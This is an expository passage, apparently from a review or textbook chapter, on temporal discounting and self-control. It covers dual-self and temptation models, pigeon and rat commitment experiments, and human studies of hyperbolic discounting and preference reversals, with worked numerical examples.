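He also explained why people can't bind themselves to save by signing a contract. American courts generally enforce compensation for a loss but not a penalty meant to compel performance. A woman might promise to pay a friend $1,000 if she fails to save, but a court would probably not make her pay, because her failure costs the friend nothing.

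### Planners, doers and the cost of temptation

In the models so far, a person is a series of decision-makers, one for each date, and each tries to outmanoeuvre the next. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin instead divided the person into two decision-makers who exist at the same time: a planner, who cares about the whole lifetime, and a doer, who makes the choices and cares only about the moment. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant, or through rules that limit what the doer can choose.

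Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that three decades of evidence favour this approach over the game between successive selves. He objects, among other things, that the game requires people to deliberate carefully yet quickly and without effort. He is defending his own model, but the objection has some force against the cinema example, where the sophisticated chooser has to reason back from the last Saturday before deciding what to do on the first.

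Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the idea more general and easier to calculate with. Their long-run self and short-run selves enjoy the same things, but each short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the satisfaction of both. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the outcome is the same as if one person maximised total satisfaction minus the satisfaction lost through self-control.

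In the earlier choice between 60 now and 100 in ten days, suppose that the long-run self doesn't discount at all, and that the effort of refusing an immediate reward reduces the value of waiting by the full value of that reward. Waiting is then worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the person takes the 60. A month earlier, neither reward is available, so she has nothing to resist and would choose the 100. If the effort of refusing reduces the value of waiting by only half as much, waiting is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and she waits. But she would still have given up as much as 30 beforehand to avoid facing the choice.

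The model also distinguishes between money in the bank and money in the pocket. If people decide how much to withdraw when they have nothing to spend it on, they save as much as they would with perfect self-control. But they spend all of a small, unexpected cash windfall, because restraint isn't worth the effort. Fudenberg and Levine also cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while their minds were busy with something else. The model accounts for this by making self-control harder under mental load, whereas a model with a fixed beta doesn't. The model is weak on timing, because in the example the effort of waiting disappears entirely if the 60 is even slightly delayed. Fudenberg and Levine conceded in *Timing and Self Control* (2012) that the standard version is too sensitive to when people make their decisions, and they revised it.

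Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, did without the second self. They imagine a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian meal, but knows that she will crave a hamburger if there is one on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer give each dish x two numbers: u(x) is how good it is for her when she has no alternative, and v(x) is how tempting it is. A menu is then worth

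max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum is over the dishes on the menu. She chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The difference between v for the most tempting dish and v for the one she chooses is the cost of self-control.

Let u be 10 for the vegetarian meal and 6 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian meal and 3 for the hamburger. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 to her, and one with only hamburgers is worth 6. At a restaurant with both, she chooses the vegetarian meal, since 10 is more than 6 + 3, but having to resist the hamburger lowers the restaurant's value to 7. Taking the hamburger off the menu would therefore be worth 3 to her, even though she wasn't going to order it. If v for the hamburger were 5, she would give in and order it, and the mixed menu would be worth 6, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

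This woman's preferences are the same in the morning and at noon, like those of the earlier chooser who wanted the apple but found the chocolate hard to refuse. In *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer apply the idea to the usual money experiments. Turning down an immediate reward takes self-control, but when both rewards are delayed there is no immediate temptation to resist. A person with stable preferences can therefore take the smaller reward when it is immediate and the larger one when both are delayed.

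Wanting to remove an option doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent. The difference between the two accounts also matters for policy. In Strotz's account, a restriction that pleases a person today frustrates the same person later, and it is unclear which wishes should count. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, removing a temptation simply makes the person better off. A smoking ban could help even former smokers who would never have relapsed, because they would no longer have to resist.

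These accounts differ on whether someone who expects to resist a temptation would still want it removed. An inconsistent chooser of the usual kind would not, but Gul and Pesendorfer's chooser might. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested this by paying people to do a tedious attention task. During the task, they could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story from someone else in the room. Beforehand, they ranked three arrangements: no story, a choice of whether to read it, and the story for certain. Toussaert then assigned the arrangements partly at random, so some people who had wanted the story removed still faced the choice.

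Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified the answers, ranked "no story" first, having the choice second and the certain story last. Only 2.5% had the ranking that standard models of inconsistency predict for people who want to commit. The first pattern could also come from people who weren't sure whether they would give in, so Toussaert asked what they expected. Almost all of them expected to resist, and only one of those who faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. People also did somewhat worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took effort.

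This is good evidence that some people want a temptation removed even though they can resist it. It is weaker evidence of how common ordinary inconsistency is. A stranger's story is a mild temptation, and the result might be quite different with cigarettes, where people often expect to fail.

### Today's choice as a precedent

People rely on resolutions more often than on physical restraints like the ropes that held Ulysses. Ainslie (2015) has a theory of how resolutions could work without an external constraint or a second self. A person makes a personal rule, such as not drinking on weekdays, and treats today's choice as a test of whether she will keep it. If she gives in now, she expects to give in next time as well, so she stands to lose a whole series of larger, later rewards.

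Hyperbolic curves make this effective because they flatten at long delays. Suppose that every thirty days a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 chooses between 60 immediately and 100 ten days later. As before, today's pair is worth 60 and 50 to her, and the pair thirty days away is worth 15 and 20. The third pair is worth 8.6 and 12.5 today, and the fourth 6 and 9.1. The table gives the running totals.

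| Choices in the series | Take the 60 every time | Wait for the 100 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

If she treats four choices as a single decision, she waits, even though her discount curve hasn't changed. Adding up the discounted rewards can't make an exponential chooser with k = 0.1 wait, because the 100 is worth 61% as much as the 60 in every pair and therefore in total. Adding them up does work for a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 0.99, who needs only three choices. So a personal rule that works isn't evidence that the discount curve is exactly hyperbolic.

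The rule has an obvious weakness, which is that she could do better still by making an exception. If she takes the 60 today and waits on the other three occasions, the total is 101.6, which beats both policies in the table. The exception is attractive every time, since every choice eventually becomes today's. She may tell herself that it is her birthday or that she has had a hard week, and that the rule can start again tomorrow.

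According to Ainslie, a person can make an exception to her own rule without weakening it only if she can believe the exception sets no precedent. He discusses Thaler's story about a senior economics professor who wins $300 on a football bet. Somebody suggests investing the money for an extra $20 a year for life, which seems absurd, although the professor would think it wrong to fritter away $300 of salary. Spending a rare windfall doesn't make a person expect to squander next month's pay. If she began to call ordinary income a windfall, she would soon stop trusting her own rule. Clear boundaries are therefore easier to defend than vague ones. But the person judging whether an exception is genuine is also the one who wants it, and Ainslie's theory gives no way to predict which excuses she will believe.

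A series with a known end has a further problem. The last of the four choices can't set a precedent, so a sophisticated chooser would expect to take the 60 then. That makes holding out on the third occasion pointless as a precedent, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to today's, as it did with the cinema coupon. Rules therefore work better when the series has no known end. In 1994 Laibson studied an endless series of saving decisions with no outside commitment. He found many possible equilibria, some better than others for the consumer at every date. He interpreted the better ones as willpower, but had no satisfactory way to predict which one a person would end up in. Fudenberg and Levine, by contrast, see it as an advantage of their model that it gives a single prediction in the standard economic applications.

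### McClennen and the third Saturday

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means following an earlier plan without being forced to, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a plan can itself give a person reason to act, because people who can follow their plans do better by their own standards than sophisticated choosers, who need constraints like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. Most decision theorists assume instead that a rational person at any point should choose as if the problem began there, ignoring any earlier plan.

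The cinema coupon example shows the argument's strength. The sophisticated chooser sees the mediocre film, worth 3, while a resolute chooser sees the Depp film, worth 13. On the first Saturday, she values waiting for the Depp film at 6.5 and seeing the mediocre one at 3. On every later Saturday, she would still rather have the Depp film ahead of her than have already used the coupon. The sophisticated policy is therefore worse by her own preferences on every Saturday, and she follows it because she correctly predicts that she wouldn't stick to a better one.

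Critics reply by asking why she should wait when the third Saturday comes. She can see the great film now, worth 8 to her, or wait for one worth 6.5. She can no longer use the coupon on the first Saturday, so it doesn't matter that waiting is better than having done that. She made the plan because of a preference she no longer has. Strotz took the same view of abandoned plans.

McClennen's case is weaker still for a single choice between 60 and 100. If the hyperbolic chooser waits resolutely, she satisfies her earlier preference at the expense of her current one, and her current self gets nothing in return. She does benefit if she would otherwise have paid for a lock, because she would have waited either way and would rather not have paid.

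Ainslie's personal rules can answer the critics' objection when choices recur. The woman who refuses the 60 because she sees it as the first of four has a reason that holds when she chooses, since she then values the whole series of larger rewards at 91.6 and the smaller ones at 89.6. The filmgoer with one coupon has no such series to consider. She may be glad on the fourth Saturday that she was someone who waits, but on the third she prefers that day's film.

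## Experiments with pigeons and other animals

Experimenters infer a pigeon's preferences from what it pecks. The method comes from operant psychology, the study of how an action's consequences change how often an animal performs it. A hungry bird faces two lit discs, called keys. Pecking one brings a little grain soon, and pecking the other brings more grain later. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a version for rats, in which one lever might bring one food pellet immediately and the other two pellets after three seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so the rat experiences both outcomes. On the others it can press either lever, which shows which outcome it prefers. By varying the amounts and delays, the experimenter can work out how quickly food loses value as the delay grows.

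Psychologists had reason to expect preference reversals before they tested for them. Ainslie recounts that in a 1967 experiment, pigeons divided their pecks between two keys in inverse proportion to the delay before each key's food arrived. If the value of a single reward also varied inversely with its delay, a bird should prefer the larger, later reward when both are far off and the smaller, sooner one when it is close.

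### A key that removes the temptation

In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, the first key led to the same two options, and the second led only to the larger, delayed reward. When T was small, the birds pecked the first key and then took the smaller reward, but when T was large, they pecked the second key.

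Hyperbolic discounting predicts this switch. Since the birds always took the smaller reward when they could, the first key in practice brought 2 seconds of grain after T seconds, and the second brought 4 seconds of grain after T + 4 seconds. For a bird with k = 1 per second, these are worth 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T). The values are 2 and 0.8 when T is zero, and 0.18 and 0.27 when T is ten seconds. They are equal at three seconds, where the preference should switch. A fixed liking for one of the keys can't explain the result, because the preference depended on T.

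Rachlin and Green called this kind of commitment a "prototype for self-control". The choice has the effect of precommitment, since it rules out the smaller reward before the bird can take it. But the bird doesn't have to foresee a change of mind, as Ulysses did. It may peck the second key simply because it values the larger reward more while both are still delayed.

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave pigeons a key that they could peck for a small immediate reward or leave alone for a larger, delayed one. Most of the birds pecked it on more than 95% of trials. Earlier in each trial, they could peck a key of a different colour, whose only effect was to prevent the later key from becoming available, so that the bird had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten birds learned to peck the early key consistently.

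The three birds that pecked the early key might just have liked its colour, or have been in the habit of pecking any lit key. Ainslie therefore included a condition in which pecking the early key didn't remove the later option. The birds didn't peck it in that condition, so when they did peck it, it was to remove the later option.

In *Annotated Bibliography*, a summary of his own research, Ainslie reports that only a minority of the birds learned to commit, but that their learning was robust. He concludes that these birds "were motivated to forestall their own future behavior". That is a fair description of what they did, but more grain reliably followed the early peck, as in the 1972 experiment, and this alone could have taught them to make it. The behavior of the seven other birds is harder to interpret. They may have preferred the small reward even at the earlier moment, or never connected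 the early key with food that came several seconds later.

People's commitments often penalise the tempting option without removing it. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes an experiment that gave pigeons the option of being punished if they later took the smaller-sooner reward. The birds sometimes chose this option, and occasionally they then took the smaller reward anyway and were punished. In those trials a bird made two conflicting choices about the same food a short time apart, which is close to a dynamic reversal. Such trials were rare, though, so some of these choices may have been mistakes.

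### Six pigeons over eleven months

The commitment experiments imply that a bird prefers the larger, later reward when both rewards are far off in time and the smaller, earlier one when both are near. Ainslie and Herrnstein tested this directly, without a commitment key, in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981). They kept six pigeons at 80% of their normal weight and gave each 40 to 45 trials a day. A peck on the green left key brought 2 seconds of grain after a delay of D seconds. A peck on the white right key brought 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird chose.

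Ainslie and Herrnstein began with a delay, D, of 0.01 seconds, which made the smaller reward practically immediate. For three birds they raised D to 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 12 seconds before returning it to 0.01. For the other three they went straight to 12 seconds and lowered D in steps. They changed D only when every bird's choices had settled, so the experiment took 320 sessions over eleven months.

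All six birds preferred the smaller reward at first and switched to the larger one as the delay, D, increased. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the smaller reward on virtually every trial. The other two chose the larger reward every time.

The return to the original delay tested whether the birds had moved towards the white key because of the delay or because they had slowly learned, over months and about 13,000 trials each, that it led to the larger reward. Four birds switched back, which shows that the delay itself was controlling their choices. The other two may have learned something lasting about waiting, or just acquired a habit of pecking the right-hand key, since the larger reward was always on that side. One of them came from each group, so the order of the delays doesn't explain why they differed from the other four.

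Ainslie and Herrnstein added the same delay to both options, as in a test for static reversals, but a bird's choices at different delays could be months apart. The result therefore shows a failure of stationarity only if we assume time invariance, which two of the six birds visibly violated. The experiment also didn't test for dynamic reversals, because no bird chose between two rewards a day ahead and then chose again when they were due.

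### Finding the shape of the curve

A reversal shows that two value curves cross, but it does not reveal their shape, because many kinds of curve can cross. In 1987 James Mazur developed a more informative method, the adjusting-delay procedure. The smaller reward comes after a fixed delay. The apparatus lengthens the delay to the larger reward if the bird keeps choosing it, and shortens that delay if the bird keeps choosing the smaller one. Eventually the bird chooses each about equally often, which means that the two are worth the same to it. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with another fixed delay.

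Suppose that the larger reward is three times the size of the smaller one, which arrives after d seconds. The two are equal in value for a hyperbolic chooser when the delay to the larger one, D, satisfies

1/(1 + kd) = 3/(1 + kD), so D = 3d + 2/k

For an exponential chooser, the corresponding result is

e^(−kd) = 3e^(−kD), so D = d + (ln 3)/k

A plot of D, the delay to the larger reward, against d, the delay to the smaller one, is a straight line under both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, but the hyperbolic line is three times as steep. An exponential chooser will always wait the same number of extra seconds for the larger reward, however far off the smaller one is. The table gives the delays in seconds for k = 1 per second, and includes Ainslie's earlier suggestion that value is the amount divided by the delay.

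| Delay to the smaller reward | Equal-value delay, exponential | Equal-value delay, amount ÷ delay | Equal-value delay, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 30 | 32 |

The lines fitted to Mazur's pigeon data had slopes well above 1, which ruled out exponential discounting at a single rate. They also crossed the vertical axis above zero, which ruled out a model that divides the amount of the reward by the delay alone. The simple hyperbola predicts both features.

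Hyperbolic discounting also predicts that the slope of the indifference function equals the ratio of the two amounts. Mazur and Biondi, in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, tested this with one food reward against two, one against three, and two against three. The slopes rose with the ratio in both species. The results also suggested that food loses value with delay perhaps four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

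An exponential can still produce a steep line if its rate is lower for larger rewards, which is the same possibility that complicated the choice between 60 and 100. A slope of 3 would require the rate for the smaller reward to be three times the rate for the larger one. The hyperbola needs no such adjustment, which is a good reason to prefer it as a description of these choices. There is more disagreement about why the animals choose this way.

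### The wait after the food

The calculations so far ignore what comes after each reward. In the laboratory another trial always follows, and a hungry animal might care most about how much food it gets per minute. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) explains that experimenters usually add a longer wait after the smaller reward, so that choosing it doesn't bring the next trial sooner. With Ainslie and Herrnstein's 60-second trials, birds that took the smaller reward gave up half the grain per minute they could have had, whatever the delay.

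Perhaps they were trying to maximise food per minute but didn't properly count the wait after eating. Suppose an animal counts the delay D before the food correctly, but treats the rest of the trial as lasting a fixed time τ, whatever its real length. It then estimates its rate of food as

A/(τ + D) = (1/τ) × A/(1 + D/τ)

which is the simple hyperbola with k = 1/τ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices. An animal with no preference at all for earlier food would therefore produce Mazur's lines. It would also reverse in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment. If τ is 2 seconds and the smaller reward is practically immediate, the smaller reward seems to bring 1 second of grain per second and the larger one 0.67. With 6 seconds added to both delays, the estimates are 0.25 and 0.33.

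The mistake would have to be large, since *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that a delay of one to five seconds typically halves a reward's value to an animal. On the hyperbola, this corresponds to a k of 0.2 to 1 per second, or a τ of one to five seconds. But the alternative is also hard to believe, because at those values of k, food a minute away would be worth less than 8% of food available now.

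Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden tested the idea with monkeys in *Postreward Delays and Systematic Biases in Measures of Animal Temporal Discounting* (2013). They found that the monkeys failed to account for how the wait after a reward depended on which option they had chosen. In another experiment, the researchers gave both options the same wait afterwards and varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys' apparent discounting depended on the length of this wait, as the formula predicts, but the length that best fitted their choices was always shorter than the real one. When the researchers made the wait more noticeable by giving a small reward at the end of it, the monkeys chose the larger-later option more often. Hayden later reviewed the wider evidence in *Time discounting and time preference in animals* and concluded that the standard tasks may greatly overestimate how much animals discount.

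*Rationalizing Decision-Making* questions whether the monkeys misjudged the wait, since animals usually time intervals of up to several minutes quite accurately. Earlier studies that varied the gap between trials also found a less clear effect on discounting.

Another reply is that steep discounting would itself make an animal seem to ignore the wait after its food, because a longer wait only postpones the next meal, which is already far off and worth little. In *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice*, Mazur (1994) let pigeons earn extra food between trials. Their preference for the smaller-sooner reward increased more when the extra food was available about every 15 seconds than when it was available about every 90 seconds, so what happened after the reward did affect their choices. Mazur found the results broadly consistent with a model in which the influence of any event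 after a choice declines hyperbolically with its delay.

Kane and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with rats. In most of their experiments, a rat pressed a lever for sugar water, getting less each time, until it chose to leave for a fresh supply. Leaving took time, and the rats generally stayed too long to maximise their intake. They left sooner when they had to wait 3 seconds before each drink instead of drinking immediately, even though the total time per press was 15 seconds in both cases. Both discounting and neglect of the wait after the drink predict this.

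A further experiment with eight other rats was more decisive. Kane and colleagues lengthened the wait after each drink from 3 to 12 seconds without shortening anything else. Staying was now less worthwhile, and the rats left about 1.4 presses earlier. If the rats had been underestimating the wait, they should have overstayed by more when it was longer, but the amount they overstayed did not differ significantly.

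The same eight rats then made ordinary choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later drinks. In both tasks, a discount function fitted the rats' behaviour better than any model of misjudged waits. The best-fitting function was a weighted average of two exponentials, one steep and one shallow. Kane and colleagues call it quasi-hyperbolic, although it falls smoothly, without the sudden drop in the beta-delta formula. For three of the eight rats, the curve fitted to the lever-and-leave task predicted the ordinary choices better than the curve fitted to those choices.

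This is good evidence that neglect of the later wait doesn't explain everything rats do. But the question is still open, because the rats had already spent many sessions in a task where that wait mattered and may have learned to notice it, as the monkeys did when it ended with a small reward. Sutlief and colleagues (2024) argue from a mathematical analysis that the errors probably arise because animals and people give too little weight to time spent outside the option they are considering, which they call the malapportionment hypothesis.

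An animal that ignores the gap between trials would also peck Rachlin and Green's commitment key when T was large, so the dispute is about why the animals' choices reverse. The answer matters a great deal for applying the results to people. The longest wait in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment was 16 seconds, and each bird faced the same kind of choice thousands of times. A person deciding whether to save for retirement waits decades and can't learn from thousands of repeated trials. If the pigeons' hyperbola comes from ignoring the gap between trials, there is no reason to expect the same curve in a decision that has no next trial.

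Even within one species, the measured discount rate may depend heavily on the task. The monkeys in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* discounted delayed rewards in the usual way when choosing between single rewards. But when choosing between sequences, they preferred those that started small and grew. A discount function could explain this preference only if later rewards were worth more than earlier ones.

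## Human choices between dated sums of money

Most studies of human discounting ask people to choose between dated sums of money, because an experimenter can describe a three-year wait in one sentence and get an answer in seconds. By comparison, Ainslie and Herrnstein took eleven months to determine the preferences of six pigeons.

### From answers to a curve

Researchers look for an indifference point, a pair of dated sums that the person answering values equally. In *Measuring time preference*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to find one. People can fill in a blank, such as the sum in a year that would be as good as $15 now. This is simple, but the answers vary widely. They can make many separate choices in random order, though they may then switch back and forth between the sooner and the later sum. Or they can work down a price list, in which one sum changes a little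 from row to row, and the researcher notes where they switch. Lists give cleaner data but are more tiring.

In a 1981 study, Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and to say how much they would want instead if they had to wait. Typical answers were $30 for three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years.

Each answer gives one point on a discount function. If $30 in three months is worth $15 now, a three-month wait halves its value. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that the three answers imply yearly rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. The table compares the answers with an exponential curve and a simple hyperbola that both start from the first answer.

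| Delay | Typical answer | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 1 year | $60 | $240 | $75 |
| 3 years | $100 | $61,440 | $195 |

An exponential discounter who wants money to double for a three-month wait would want it to double twelve times for a three-year wait. A hyperbola fits people's answers far better, but the answers grew even more slowly with delay than it predicts. This may be partly because people discount larger sums at lower rates.

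Calculations like these also assume that twice the money brings twice the satisfaction. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption makes people who dislike risk look more impatient than they are. Suppose that satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum, and that someone is indifferent between $64 now and $100 later. The wait removes 20% of the satisfaction, but a calculation from the sums alone gives 36%.

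The answers Thaler collected show a falling discount rate but no reversal, because one of the two payments was always immediate. Green, Fristoe and Myerson looked for reversals in 1994, again with hypothetical money. They offered choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months, then added the same delay to both payments. People who had chosen the smaller sum switched to the larger one when the added delay was long enough. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), Kirby and Herrnstein also varied both delays, and 34 of their 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays became shorter. The researchers changed the delays in the questions rather than waiting for time to pass, so these were static reversals.

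In 1995, Myerson and Green fitted curves to individuals' choices between hypothetical sums and found that a hyperbola described the choices better than an exponential. In later experiments, reported in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, Green, Myerson and Macaux delayed the sooner payment as well. The longer the delay to the sooner payment, the less people discounted the later one, as expected if the discount rate falls with delay.

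A better fit is weaker evidence for a formula that can take more shapes than its rival. A generalised hyperbola, for instance, includes the exponential as a limiting case, so it can always fit at least as well. Counting the adjustable constants in each formula doesn't fully correct for this. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares the generalised hyperbola with a formula called constant sensitivity, which has the same number of constants. Constant sensitivity can also describe people whose discount rate rises with delay, so it can fit more patterns of answers.

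The basic pattern extends beyond American students. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices in their local currencies. They found consistent rates of several departures from exponential discounting, including present bias.

### Predicting where a reversal will fall

If a hyperbola describes someone's preferences, it should also predict which choices that person will reverse. Suppose a person with k = 0.1 per month can have £820 in a year or £1,000 some time after that. A year ahead, she prefers the £1,000 only if it comes less than 4.8 months after the £820. On the day the £820 arrives, she will wait for the £1,000 only if it is less than 2.2 months away. She should therefore reverse her choice only if the payments are 2.2 to 4.8 months apart.

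Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill tested predictions of this kind in a preregistered study, *In search of the preference reversal zone* (2022). They first asked 282 people to make hypothetical choices between various immediate sums and either £820 or £1,000 delayed by a week to two years. They fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to each person's answers, with separate discount rates for the two amounts, because an exponential can predict reversals only if the smaller sum has the higher rate.

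A computer then wrote new pairs of questions for each person. Both questions in a pair offered the same two sums with the same time gap between them, but the £820 was delayed in one and available immediately in the other. Some gaps were short enough that the person should always wait, and some were long enough that the person should never wait. The rest fell in the middle of the range where the fitted curve predicted a reversal.

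People nearly always chose as predicted when the gap was short or long. But in the range where they were predicted to reverse their preference, the great majority took the £820 both times. Reversals were rare, and neither curve better predicted where they occurred.

The hyperbola predicted answers to the new questions somewhat better as a whole, and was more accurate than the exponential for 75 of the 107 people in the final analysis. But when Glautier and colleagues fitted the curves to all the answers together, an exponential with a single rate fitted best overall. Its lead depended on how badly the hyperbola fitted some people, since the single-rate hyperbola was the best model for more individuals (42, compared with 36 for the exponential).

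This test was demanding because the delays in the new questions averaged 54 months, compared with about four in the first set, so predicting the new choices meant extrapolating the curves well beyond the range of the original answers. Glautier and colleagues think people would have reversed their preferences at shorter gaps. The sample was also unusual because the researchers excluded 89 people whose valuations didn't fall steadily enough with delay and another 84 who didn't discount the smaller sum more steeply than the larger one.

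Still, earlier results were similar. Glautier and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Kable and Glimcher added sixty days to the delay for both options. Even when a person's own hyperbolic discount curve predicted a reversal, most people didn't change their choice, and those who did were as likely to switch in one direction as the other.

Kirby and Herrnstein could find a reversal at any point, whereas Glautier and colleagues had to predict where it would occur. A discount curve can therefore fit a person's answers well without reliably predicting when that person will switch to the smaller, sooner sum.

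### Splitting the wait

Suppose that to someone, $100 in eight months is worth $80 today. To her, $100 in four months is also worth $85 today, and $100 in month eight is worth $85 in month four. Discounting over the two four-month waits in turn leaves 85% of 85% of the value, or about 72%, compared with 80% over the single eight-month wait.

People discount more over a period when they consider it in parts, a pattern researchers call subadditivity. If people weight delayed sums by a discount function, their choices at one sitting can't show this pattern, whatever the function's shape. The weight at eight months relative to today must equal the weight at four months relative to today multiplied by the weight at eight months relative to four.

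This person has no present bias, because she treats the first four months exactly like the second four. Yet she would look hyperbolic in the usual experiment, where one payment is always immediate. Her answer for a four-month delay would imply that money loses 39% of its value in a year, while her answer for an eight-month delay would imply only 28%.

Daniel Read drew attention to this problem in his 2001 paper "Is time-discounting hyperbolic or subadditive?". All three of his experiments showed strong subadditivity, and he found no evidence that people were more patient about a later interval than about an earlier one of the same length. Read concluded that subadditivity might explain the falling discount rates that other researchers had taken as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. But it can't explain the reversals that Kirby and Herrnstein found, because the delay between their two rewards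 stayed the same.

In 2003 Ariel Rubinstein offered an explanation that also covers reversals. He suggested that people compare the sums with each other and the dates with each other, rather than calculating a value for each option. If the options seem similar in one respect, people decide by the other. In the earlier choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, "now" and "tomorrow" seem quite different, so the date may decide it. Delays of 30 and 31 days seem much the same, so the person takes the larger sum. Rubinstein reported experiments in which people's choices contradicted both hyperbolic and exponential discounting and fitted his account better.

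The similarity account also predicts dynamic reversals, because two dates that are 30 and 31 days away become "now" and "tomorrow" 30 days later. Its weakness is that, without a rule for what counts as similar, a researcher can explain almost any pair of answers after seeing them.

People tend to discount less when a question gives the date of a payment instead of the time until it. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect*, discuss the possibility that a period seems shorter when people see its end date. A discount function takes only the length of the delay as an input, so it cannot represent this effect of wording.

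### Payment dates and spending dates

Economists' more basic objection to these experiments is that people can spend money before or after they receive it. Suppose someone can borrow at 5% a year and has to choose between $100 today and $110 in a year. However badly she wants to spend money today, she should choose the $110, because she can borrow $104.76 against it immediately. If everybody reasoned like this, their answers would reflect the interest rates available to them, not their patience.

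People don't reason like this in most experiments. Thaler's participants wanted their money to double in three months, a far higher rate than any bank pays or most lenders charge. James Andreoni and colleagues reported in 2018 that people judge the payments in isolation and don't look for ways to profit by saving or borrowing. These findings weaken the objection, but they don't show how or when people imagine using the money.

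Experiments with very short delays suggest that the time of enjoyment matters. In *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015), Ainslie reports that people showed the reversal pattern when the reward was relief from a loud noise, but not when it was small amounts of money received over a single session. A likely reason is that people can't spend money during an experiment, so receiving it ten minutes earlier doesn't let them enjoy it any sooner, whereas they enjoy silence immediately.

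Expected changes in a person's circumstances can also make exponential discounting look hyperbolic. Noor, an economist at Boston University, showed that exponential discounting could produce the usual answers about money if people expect to be consuming slightly more in future. Suppose someone's monthly spending will rise by 10% next month and stay at that level, and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her spending. An extra dollar will then bring her about 9% less satisfaction in any later month than it would now. In a single session, she looks like a beta-delta chooser with a beta of 0.91. But she won't reverse her plans, because she knew about the rise when she made them.

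Doubts about whether a payment will arrive can have a similar effect, as in the model of unknown hazards. *Why wait?* argues more broadly that slower growth in rewards looks the same in people's choices as faster discounting. Choices about money alone therefore can't distinguish these explanations, so many researchers now use food or unpleasant work, which people consume or do at a known time.

### Shrinking money without a delay

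People may also find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by using choices that required the same arithmetic but involved no delay.

Enke and colleagues asked people to value sums such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removes 4% of what is left. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, and the experimenters paid it immediately. They call this question an atemporal mirror because it requires the same steps as valuing $50 in twelve months at a constant discount rate. Impatience, temptation and doubts about future payment can't affect the answer, because nobody has to wait. Any valuation other than the correct one is a mistake that can cost the person money.

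Five hundred people completed 18 price lists with delays and the 18 matching mirrors, and half of them did the mirrors first. The delayed payments were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years. Enke and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found little evidence of systematic differences between real and hypothetical payments. For the mirrors, participants had a one-in-five chance of a real bonus that could depend on their choices.

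The mirrors produced the same hyperbolic pattern as the delays. People valued a sum too low when it shrank only a few times and too high when it shrank many times. Their implied yearly discount rate fell almost nine-tenths as fast with the number of times the sum shrank as it did with the length of a delay.

Enke and colleagues then fitted the beta-delta formula to the mirror answers. They estimated a delta of 0.96, the rate they had set, and a beta of 0.85. Economists would normally interpret such a beta as strong evidence of present bias, but here it could come only from mistakes in valuation. For the delay questions, they estimated a beta of 0.77.

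Mistakes can produce this pattern. Suppose someone has only a rough idea of the correct value of a shrunken $100, so her answer falls 30% of the way from that value to $50.

| Times shrunk | Correct value | Her answer | Shrinkage per step that her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.00 | $82.20 | 17.8% |
| 12 | $61.27 | $57.89 | 4.5% |
| 84 | $3.24 | $17.27 | 2.1% |

The true rate is 4% at every step, but her answers suggest a rate that starts high and falls steeply. She isn't sensitive enough to the number of steps. If she is equally insensitive to the number of months in a delay, an experimenter will find a hyperbolic curve even if she discounts exponentially.

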